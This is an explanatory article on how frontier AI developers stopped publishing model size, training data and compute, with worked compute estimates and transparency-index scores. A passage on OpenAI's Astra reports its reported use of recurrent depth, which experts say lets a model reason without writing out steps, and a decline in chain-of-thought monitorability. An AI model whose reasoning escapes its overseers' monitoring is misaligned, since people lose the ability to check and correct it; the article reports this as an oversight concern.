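# Declining technical openness at frontier AI developers

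## What developers used to publish, and what it let outsiders work out

Technical openness in artificial intelligence means publishing a model's design and size, what data it was trained on, how much computing the training took and what method was used. Until about 2022, frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, routinely published most of these details. OpenAI left them out of its GPT-4 report in March 2023, and most of its rivals have since done the same.

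When developers publish less, researchers can no longer repeat their work, and violations of AI rules become harder to detect. A red line is a rule that forbids a kind of AI system, behaviour or development outright. Some breaches of red lines would be self-revealing, because the violator would announce or publish the work. The less developers publish, the fewer breaches will come to light this way, so the public might not find out if a company crossed a red line today.

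### The terms

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its architecture is the design of its network, including the number of layers, their width and how they connect. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers set during training, and the model's size is its number of parameters. Most early models used every parameter for each prediction, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, called the active parameters. Training data is measured in tokens, the pieces of text or code that the model takes in, each a word or part of a word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

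When developers still published a model's size, amount of training data and compute, those three numbers mattered more than the other design and training choices. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained a wide range of models at OpenAI, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that prediction error fell smoothly as each of the three grew. Doubling the parameters cut the error by about 5%. Changing the network's shape at a fixed size, say by making it deeper and narrower, changed the error by only a few percent. An outsider who knew the three numbers therefore knew a good deal about how well the model would predict text.

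In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of data; post-training then shapes how it reasons and behaves. The scaling results concern pretraining. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that capability gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, although more computing in pretraining still helps. Outsiders would therefore learn less from the three numbers about a 2026 model than they did about a 2020 one.

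A model has open weights when anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The developer may still keep the training data and code secret.

### The GPT-3 paper

The best example from the open period is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 with ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives its size as 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, and its training data as 300 billion tokens. The paper also lists the learning rate and batch size, and gives the same details for seven smaller versions. It names the chips (Nvidia's V100) and the company that provided the cluster (Microsoft).

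They described the data in nearly as much detail. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the training mix. Pages that Reddit users had linked to made up 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. Filtering had reduced the Common Crawl material from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average and through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl material.

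Brown and colleagues also disclosed a mistake. They had meant to remove any text that overlapped with their tests from the training data, but a bug in the filter let some overlaps through, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They measured the effect of the overlaps, marked the doubtful scores and left out some tests, so readers could decide how far to trust the results.

Even this disclosure left out which books were used. The book collections appear only as "Books1" and "Books2", with the remark that they came from the internet.

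Still, developers published enough detail for outsiders to check the facts against each other. Kaplan and colleagues gave a formula for the number of parameters in a network of this design: 12 × the number of layers × the width squared. For GPT-3 that comes to 173.9 billion. Adding the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the position of each token brings the total to 174.6 billion, which matches the more precise figure in the GPT-3 paper's appendix.

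### From parameters and tokens to compute

The most useful calculation needs only two of the published numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

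For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues reported 3.14 × 10^23, slightly less because they used the unrounded parameter count. They calculated their figure with the same rule rather than measuring it on the machines, so the agreement shows only that the published numbers are consistent and that an outsider can reproduce the developer's own estimate.

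The rule omits the operations that compare each token with the others in its context. Brown and colleagues say these typically make up less than 10% of the total for the models they studied. For GPT-3, the formula in Kaplan and colleagues' paper gives less than 2%.

The design of the model can upset the rule much more badly, as some of the models in the GPT-3 paper's appendix show:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per parameter per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
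|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google | 355 million | 250 billion | 6 | 5.33 × 10^20 |
| T5-11B | Google | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 3 | 3.30 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 13B | OpenAI | 12.85 billion | 300 billion | 6 | 2.31 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 175B | OpenAI | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 6 | 3.14 × 10^23 |

T5 has two halves, and each token passes through only one of them, so the factor drops from 6 to 3. Someone who did not know this would overestimate T5's compute twofold. The error can be much larger for a mixture-of-experts model. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google's Switch Transformer had 1,500 billion parameters but used only 0.1% of them for each token. Using the full count in the rule would overestimate its compute about a thousandfold. Outsiders therefore need to know a model's architecture, even though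 it hardly affects performance.

### What the compute figure told outsiders

**The scale of the run.** Dividing the total operations in a training run by the speed of a chip gives the chip time. An appendix to *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper about a tool for tracking the energy use of training, does this for GPT-3. Using the top speed of the fastest V100, 130 trillion operations a second, it estimates about 310 chips running for 90 days and 189 megawatt-hours of electricity.

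That was much too low. Patterson and colleagues, who had OpenAI's own measurements, put the energy at 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly seven times as much, and the emissions at 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The outsiders had assumed that each chip drew 250 watts, but OpenAI measured about 325, including the chip's share of the system, which explains part of the gap. Most of the gap must come from the chips' speed. The measured energy implies that each chip ran at roughly 25 trillion operations a second, less than a fifth of its top speed, so training would have taken something like 1,600 chips for 90 days. The outsiders' operation count was sound, but they misjudged the speed the chips actually reached, which OpenAI's paper had not given.

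A lower assumed speed brings the outside estimate close to the truth. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, uses 28 trillion operations a second and a cluster of 10,000 chips, which gives about 13 days of training. A footnote in a later revision says there is no such estimate for GPT-4 because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training.

Outsiders could use chip time to estimate what a model cost to train. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) started from the price of the chips, servers and networking equipment, and counted the value this hardware lost during a training run as a cost of that run. By this method, hardware cost about $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4 over each model's whole development, including experiments. They also used the author lists to estimate staff costs from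 the number of contributors, which rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4.

These estimates are rough. Cottier and colleagues thought their figures for single training runs on ordinary commercial chips were accurate to within a factor of three or four. They could check their method only against the very few developers that had published both the computing they used and what it cost. One was Meta, whose training log for OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3, recorded 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues' method gave $0.7 million, and a simpler one based on cloud rental prices gave $1.5 million.

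OPT-175B showed that another large technology company could build a model like GPT-3. A publicly funded research collaboration could too. The BigScience workshop trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, for about $3 million, including experiments. That is a lot for a university department, but a consortium or a mid-sized state could afford it. A reader of the GPT-3 paper in 2020 could therefore draw up a plausible and fairly long list of organisations able to build the next such model. By contrast, Cottier and colleagues estimated that buying the hardware used to train GPT-4 would have cost $800 million.

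Published training details would have let outsiders check whether a run broke a legal limit on compute. If a 2020 law had capped training runs at 10^23 FLOP, readers could have used OpenAI's own GPT-3 paper to show that the full model exceeded the cap threefold and that the 13-billion-parameter version stayed well below it. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they could have used the same paper to show that OpenAI had complied.

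The rule covers only the final run, and the second verdict could change if it covered all the compute used in development. The seven smaller versions of GPT-3 added another 14% to the final run's compute, and failed runs and trials added more. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, with a middle value of 2.2. At the upper end, GPT-3's development would have used about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and broken the looser cap too. Outsiders could not have worked out from the paper alone whether it did.

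These checks also depend on the developer telling the truth. A company trying to hide a violation could have published lower numbers that were just as consistent. The checks can catch careless errors, but someone would have to follow the recipe and fail to get the promised result to catch a deliberate one.

### Four things called openness

A developer can share any one of its methods, data, weights and safety tests without the others. For GPT-3, OpenAI published its methods in detail and described its data without releasing them. It kept the weights private and sold access to the model through an online interface. It also published tests of possible harm. For instance, Brown and colleagues reported that for 83% of the 388 occupations tested, GPT-3 was more likely to follow the occupation with a word for a man than with one for a woman. They also reported monitoring online forums for signs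 that people were misusing language models.

*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) reports that Meta released Llama 2's architecture and weights. Meta held back the code for the part of post-training that relies on human judgments of the model's answers, along with the reward model, a second model that scores those answers. Downloadable weights let anyone run a model, alter it and confirm its parameter count (N). They do not reveal the number of training tokens (D), so someone who has only the weights cannot complete the compute calculation.

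The word "open" hides these differences, which sometimes benefits the developer. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) objects that developers falsely promote downloadable models as "open source", in most cases without releasing the pretraining data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses the term "open-washing" for marketing a system as open to sway regulators and customers while withholding what they would need to examine it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has tried to settle what the term means for AI. Its definition, as *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) summarises it, requires the weights, the code and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about them. GPT-3 doesn't meet this definition because OpenAI did not release the weights, and Llama 2 doesn't because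 Meta held back code. But outsiders can sometimes check a compute limit even for a model that fails the definition, as with GPT-3, whose paper gives both of the numbers needed for the calculation.

Developers now usually report safety tests in a system card, a document published with a model that covers its tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reviews OpenAI's public documents for each generation of models. It found research papers for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and system cards on safety and deployment for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Several models in between had only product pages, with facts such as how much text the model accepts at once. A regulator may learn a great deal from a system card's long account of dangerous behaviour, but readers cannot work out how large the training run was unless the card also gives the number of parameters and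 training tokens.

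## What each developer stopped publishing, from GPT-4 to 2026

In March 2023, OpenAI abruptly stopped publishing nearly everything about how it built its models. Google did the same two months later. Anthropic had less to stop publishing, because it never disclosed the size of a commercial model. Meta continued publishing the longest of the four. It described its largest model in detail in July 2024 and did not release a closed flagship until April 2026.

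The table shows what each developer disclosed about some of its main models. A dash means that no disclosure by the developer is known.

| Model | Date | Architecture | Parameters | Data | Compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Full | 175 billion | Sources, shares, 300 billion tokens | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Chip type |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | Full | 540 billion | Sources, shares, 780 billion tokens | About 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 6,144 TPU v4 chips |
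| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Type only | — | Broad kinds | — | — |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | Type only | — | Broad kinds | "More than PaLM" | Chip type |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | Type only | — | Broad kinds | — | Chip types |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | — | — | Broad kinds | — | Cloud providers |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Full | 405 billion | Shares by subject, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Up to 16,000 H100 chips |
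| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | Outline | 400 billion (17 billion active) | Broad kinds, about 22 trillion tokens | Chip hours | H100 chips |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Promised for later | — | Broad kinds | — | More than 100,000 GPUs |

### Early signs at OpenAI

In its charter of April 2018, nearly five years before GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It did not give commercial competition as a reason to publish less.

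GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, was the first big case of a developer holding back a model. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk, so it released the weights in stages: a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version with 1.5 billion in November. This differed from later secrecy because OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture and size at once, along with an account of how it had collected 8 million web pages to train on.

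OpenAI and one of its former policy leads, Miles Brundage, later disagreed about what the GPT-2 release meant, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's abilities seemed to call for, partly because many of its safety and policy staff expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level general ability, to arrive in one sudden jump. Brundage, who had worked on the release, answered that it fitted the company's present practice of gradual release: "The model was released incrementally, with lessons shared at each step." The dates support him, since OpenAI held GPT-2 back as a step toward publishing it.

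Documentation had already thinned before GPT-4. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 on a model from the GPT-3.5 series. Afridi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had no main technical paper and that public information about it was scattered across alignment studies, product announcements and model pages. They judged GPT-3.5 less transparent to researchers than GPT-3.

### The GPT-4 report

With GPT-4, OpenAI made the omission explicit. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a short section on its own scope, where the company gives two reasons for leaving so much out: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". On those grounds OpenAI withheld:

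- the architecture, including the model's size
- the hardware
- the training compute
- how it built the dataset
- the training method

The list ends with "or similar", which covers most other things a reader might ask for.

Readers could have guessed most of what OpenAI did disclose about how it built GPT-4. The company said the model was a Transformer, the network design behind almost all language models of the time. It was trained to predict the next token, using public data, such as internet data, and licensed data. OpenAI then adjusted the model using human judgments of its answers.

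OpenAI told journalists slightly more about GPT-4. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune interviewed several of the researchers for *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023). Jakub Pachocki, then a member of the technical staff, told him that GPT-4's greater size and additional training data seemed to explain part of its improved accuracy. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the alignment team, said OpenAI had spent about six months on post-training, partly using feedback from ChatGPT users and partly using conversations GPT-4 had generated. The researchers would not tell Kahn the model's size, the number of chips needed to train and run it, or its carbon footprint.

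The report does contain one real piece of research on scaling, and OpenAI presented it in a way that kept the compute secret. The researchers predicted GPT-4's final error with this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the error at the end of training and C is the training compute. The constant c is the part of the error that remains however much compute is used, while a and b set how fast the rest falls. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and made its prediction shortly after the main run began. The prediction was very close. But OpenAI did not publish the three constants, and it rescaled the chart so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, so readers could see that the method worked but not how much compute GPT-4 had taken.

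OpenAI was more forthcoming where the training data affected its test scores. It admitted that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally entered the training data, and it left out those results. It also said it had deliberately trained on some of the practice problems that accompany a school mathematics test. Readers could therefore still judge the scores with some care, much as they could with GPT-3, but they could no longer rebuild the model.

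At least one paper tried to estimate the missing numbers within weeks. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) said that the GPT-4 report left out almost everything needed to understand the architecture. It used the scaling chart and older scaling laws to estimate that GPT-4 had on the order of 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. By the rule C = 6 × N × D, that would mean 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, about 9,000 times GPT-3's compute. This is almost certainly far too high. Cottier and colleagues later put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at roughly 22 times that of GPT-3, so computing would have had to become about 400 times cheaper in under three years, which did not happen.

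In 2023, OpenAI planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### Sutskever's defence, and the critics

The GPT-4 report cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, told Kahn that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to copy GPT-4 quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, once models could easily do great harm.

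OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research openly (Vincent, 2023). He argued that if AGI will one day be extremely powerful, open-sourcing it makes no sense, and he expected everyone to see this within a few years.

The safety argument is a good reason not to release the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall them. It is a weaker defence of the GPT-4 report. OpenAI had already kept GPT-3's weights private, and in 2023 it also stopped publishing facts such as the parameter count, which nobody could use to run the model. Even with a full recipe, a careless developer would have needed hardware worth about $800 million, on Cottier and colleagues' estimate, to build something just as capable. The few companies with that much to spend were mostly OpenAI's commercial rivals. Competition therefore better explains why OpenAI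 withheld these details in 2023, as Sutskever himself had told Fortune.

Blogger Tim Boucher, discussing the interview in *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*, thought Sutskever had unintentionally made a strong case against letting any profit-making company control AGI.

Other critics were more concerned about research. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the AI company Nomic, wrote on Twitter that the 98-page paper on GPT-4 proudly declared that OpenAI was "disclosing *nothing* about the contents of their training set", which was only a slight exaggeration. Vincent reported the complaint that secrecy went against OpenAI's founding principles and made its work harder to replicate. He also reported the more serious objection that secrecy would make it harder for people outside the company to develop safeguards against the threats posed by systems like GPT-4.

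Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly reversed Sutskever's position two years later. VICE reported that a Reddit user asked him whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research. Altman replied that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not the top priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) tied the remark to the shock caused by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had just released a strong model with open weights.

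In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. The larger has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and OpenAI disclosed that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. It gave the amount of training data only as "trillions of tokens". Two days later it launched its flagship, GPT-5, with closed weights and did not disclose the parameter count.

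By then, a single parameter count would have been less informative anyway. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower model for harder reasoning, and a router that chooses between them. Afridi and colleagues point out that this makes "the model" hard to separate from the product around it.

### Google

Google disclosed as much about PaLM as OpenAI had about GPT-3. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) gave the model's size as 540 billion parameters in 118 layers and its training data as 780 billion tokens. Half of the data was social media conversations, 27% was filtered web pages and 13% was books, and the rest was code, Wikipedia and news. At the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute.

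The change at Google began in February 2023, before the GPT-4 report and less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Tiku and De Vynck (2023) reported in the Washington Post that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told his staff that month to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products.

The first flagship under the new policy was PaLM 2, in May 2023. In the *PaLM 2 Technical Report*, Google declined to give the model's size or architectural details, but said that the largest PaLM 2 was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM and used more training compute. Six days after the launch, Jennifer Elias of CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Those figures work out to 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, nearly three times PaLM's, and are consistent with both of Google's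 statements.

When Google released Gemini in December 2023, it published the sizes of only the two smallest versions, which run on phones and have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. In later reports, Google disclosed that Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mixture-of-experts model and that it had trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips each. It did not disclose the number of groups or the length of the run. It also left out the total and active parameter counts, so outsiders could not apply the compute rule.

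Holding back research on methods goes further than leaving a model's size out of its report, because outsiders may then not know that a technique exists. Heikkilä and Morris (2025) reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, stricter vetting and more layers of approval. Their sources were current and former researchers, one of whom doubted that the company would now publish anything like the 2017 paper in which Google scientists introduced the Transformer, the design GPT-4 uses.

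The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot count the papers that were never published. But Google DeepMind did not dispute that its policy had changed. It said it was updating its rules and that its teams would still be able to publish and contribute to wider research.

Google now releases models so often that a method used in one flagship could be in several successors before the six-month embargo on its paper ends. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three new Gemini 4 models from Google in nine days, after an earlier one that autumn.

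### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published the sizes of its early research models. The largest had 52 billion parameters, and the company used models of that size in its work on training assistants to be helpful and harmless. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, and has not published a parameter count for any commercial version released so far.

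Anthropic's descriptions of its training data have stayed general. In the Claude 3 model card of March 2024, it listed public information from the internet up to August 2023, non-public data from third parties, data from paid contractors and data it generated itself. It did not say how much data came from each source or how much it used in total. It named Amazon and Google as the cloud providers whose hardware it used.

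A few facts about compute have come out informally. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that had cost "a few $10M's to train", but said he would not give an exact number. A month later Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic had contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. The US government had used that figure as a reporting threshold in 2023.

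Anthropic's statement to Mollick gives an upper bound on compute, which would have been enough for a regulator if the law had set a cap of 10^26 FLOP. But the company did not publish the parameter and token counts behind that bound. Readers could at least check that GPT-3's published numbers agreed with each other, whereas for this bound they have to rely on Anthropic's word, as relayed by Mollick.

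Elon Musk's company xAI has been less consistent. In March 2024 it released the weights of Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, about a quarter of them active for each token. It described the training data only as a large amount of text. It withheld the weights of its later flagship models at launch, though it released those of one older model in 2025. In November 2025 Musk told an investment conference that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. If he was right, he disclosed more about the size of a leading American model than most technical reports had since 2022. Nobody outside xAI could check the number, and compute can't be calculated from it without the number of active parameters.

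### Meta

For three years Meta was the main exception to the decline in openness among large American developers, but it soon began to disclose less about its training data. In February 2023, Touvron and colleagues listed every source in the training mix for the first Llama models by name and share. For Llama 2, five months later, they described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, though they still gave the total of 2 trillion tokens.

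*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is the most detailed account of a frontier model from an American company since PaLM. Meta's researchers described a model with 405 billion parameters in 126 layers, which they trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 H100 chips. They reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. They also counted 466 interruptions during one 54-day stretch of training, most of them unexpected. They broke the data down by subject (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages) but did not name its sources.

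Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card instead of a paper, leaving out most of how it had prepared the data, chosen the design and run the training. It still published the basic numbers. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and Meta reported about 22 trillion training tokens and 2.38 million chip hours. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would require each chip to run at about 260 trillion operations a second, around a quarter of the H100's top speed. That is plausible, so an outsider could still have checked Llama 4 against a compute limit.

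Meta trained Maverick partly on the outputs of Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger, unreleased model with nearly 2 trillion parameters. Applying a limit that counts a teacher model's compute would require Behemoth's figures as well as Maverick's.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that open source was the way forward for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 Meta replaced its flagship model, Llama 4, with Muse Spark, whose weights outsiders cannot download. They can no longer count the flagship's parameters and have to rely on what Meta tells them.

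### The flagships of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a large set of documents that included some information about training. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reported that, in the launch announcement, OpenAI said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips) at its Stargate site in Texas. This is more than OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4's hardware, but outsiders still cannot calculate the training compute because OpenAI left out the length of the run and the speed the chips reached.

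OpenAI filled in a public summary form on Astra's training content for the European Union's AI Act. It confirmed that it had obtained private datasets from third parties by means other than the licences described elsewhere in the form. These datasets contained text, images, video and audio. Developers are asked to name such datasets only if they are already publicly known, and OpenAI entered "N/A". It described the datasets it did not name as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The GPT-3 paper had given each source's share of the training mix.

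OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mostly about tests. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the training itself. In its safety overview, OpenAI attributed Astra's better alignment partly to changes in the mix of pretraining data and in how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's launch post included praise from customers at the legal software company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street.

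Two days before Astra's launch, the technology publication The Information reported the most important fact about its architecture, which was that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, compares an ordinary network to an assembly line with many workstations. With recurrent depth, the product passes through a smaller set of workstations several times. The model can therefore do more computing on a problem without having more parameters or writing out the intermediate steps in words.

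Safety researchers were alarmed because developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if The Information's report was correct, OpenAI appeared to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry." Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra itself than about OpenAI making the technique normal and competitors taking it further.

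Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm. According to Kahn, they said that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design so that people could still read the model's reasoning, which amounts to confirming that Astra uses the technique to some extent. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later but gave no date. He also argued that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. As Olson notes, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether the looped design caused the decrease. On 9 September the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka was still discussing Astra's architecture as rumour.

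The red line Adler had in mind was an informal norm, and people can reasonably dispute whether limited use of the technique crosses it. But some experts considered the design choice forbidden, and outsiders learned of it because someone told a reporter. OpenAI discussed it only afterwards.

Recurrent depth would also upset the compute calculation. The rule assumes that a token passes through each parameter once. If a share s of the parameters sits in layers that the token passes through r times, and training runs through every loop in full, then the estimate becomes:

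C = 6 × N × D × (1 + s × (r − 1))

If half of a model's parameters sat in layers that each token passed through four times, training would take 2.5 times as much computing as the ordinary rule suggests. Outsiders who did not know about the loops would underestimate the total. For Astra, both the share of parameters in looped layers (s) and the number of passes through them (r) are unknown.

The launches of November 2026 were mainly about price and performance. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking. It overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had offered first to people working on cyber defence (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). TecAdmin took its facts about these models from the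 developers' own pages. Its table for Fable 5.2 lists the price, a context window of a million tokens, the maximum answer length and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, but not parameters or training compute. All the November flagships that TecAdmin lists have closed weights.

Even claims about efficiency are hard to interpret without technical details. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claimed that it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional tasks at 5% of the cost. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, points out that the two models have the same input and output prices per token. The saving may therefore come from how many tokens each model used or from the test conditions, and FORSMILE could not find a breakdown in OpenAI's announcement.

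## How the decline is measured

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most thorough attempt to measure the decline. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published it three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT. The average company scored 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change across the industry because the companies scored and the questions used also changed, but the frontier developers did lose a lot of points.

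The index started too late to record the biggest change. Its first edition came out seven months after the GPT-4 report, and the researchers never scored GPT-3 or PaLM on the same scale.

### How a score is formed

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about its flagship model. The score is the number of yes answers. The 34 "upstream" questions cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and release. The 36 "downstream" questions cover who uses the model, under what rules, and how the company monitors it.

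The team has changed how it collects evidence. In 2023 the researchers searched for what ten companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports answering all 100 questions, and 14 did. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies and received seven reports. They then compiled reports themselves for six companies they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI. An AI agent searched for material they had missed.

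Two researchers score every indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgments and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team then sends each company its draft scores and gives it a week to respond. This stage raised the average score by nearly 10 points in 2025, and AI21 Labs gained 19. So a gap of a few points between two companies may only mean that one put more effort into its replies.

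### One indicator: the size of GPT-4's training data

GPT-4 got a zero for data size in the 2024 edition of the index, which is hosted by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). According to the score sheet, CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a developer earns the point by disclosing the size of the data it used to build the model, in a suitable unit such as tokens or bytes, to one significant figure. "4 trillion tokens" would be enough. The scorers found no figure for GPT-4 and quoted the passage in which OpenAI declined to give further details.

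GPT-3 would have passed by this standard because OpenAI gave a figure of 300 billion training tokens, but the company's later gpt-oss models would fail because "trillions of tokens" is not a specific figure.

The scorers cited the same passage when they gave GPT-4 zeros for training compute, training time and hardware. But OpenAI earned points for naming Microsoft as the hardware's owner, describing the stages of training, explaining how it filtered out erotic text, and setting out protections for the workers who labelled its data. It scored 49 out of 100, although it kept the model's size, data and compute secret.

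### The 2025 results

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. xAI and the image-generator developer Midjourney tied for last with 14. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford's annual AI Index report, lists Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35, Meta at 31 and the French developer Mistral at 18. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba entered the index with scores of 32 and 26.

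Companies disclosed least about what had gone into their models. On average they earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three or fewer. On the five upstream questions about the properties of the training data, such as its size and languages, the average score was 15%, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero.

The companies averaged 26% on the nine questions about compute. More than half of them earned a point on only one question, which was about naming their compute supplier. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final training run took, and both earned all nine points.

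Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. The compute figures are outside estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, and they are bound to be least certain for the most secretive developers. But the published costs fit the pattern. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated $90 million for hardware alone. IBM and Writer, the two companies that fully disclose their compute, are therefore training models much too small to come near a limit aimed at frontier models.

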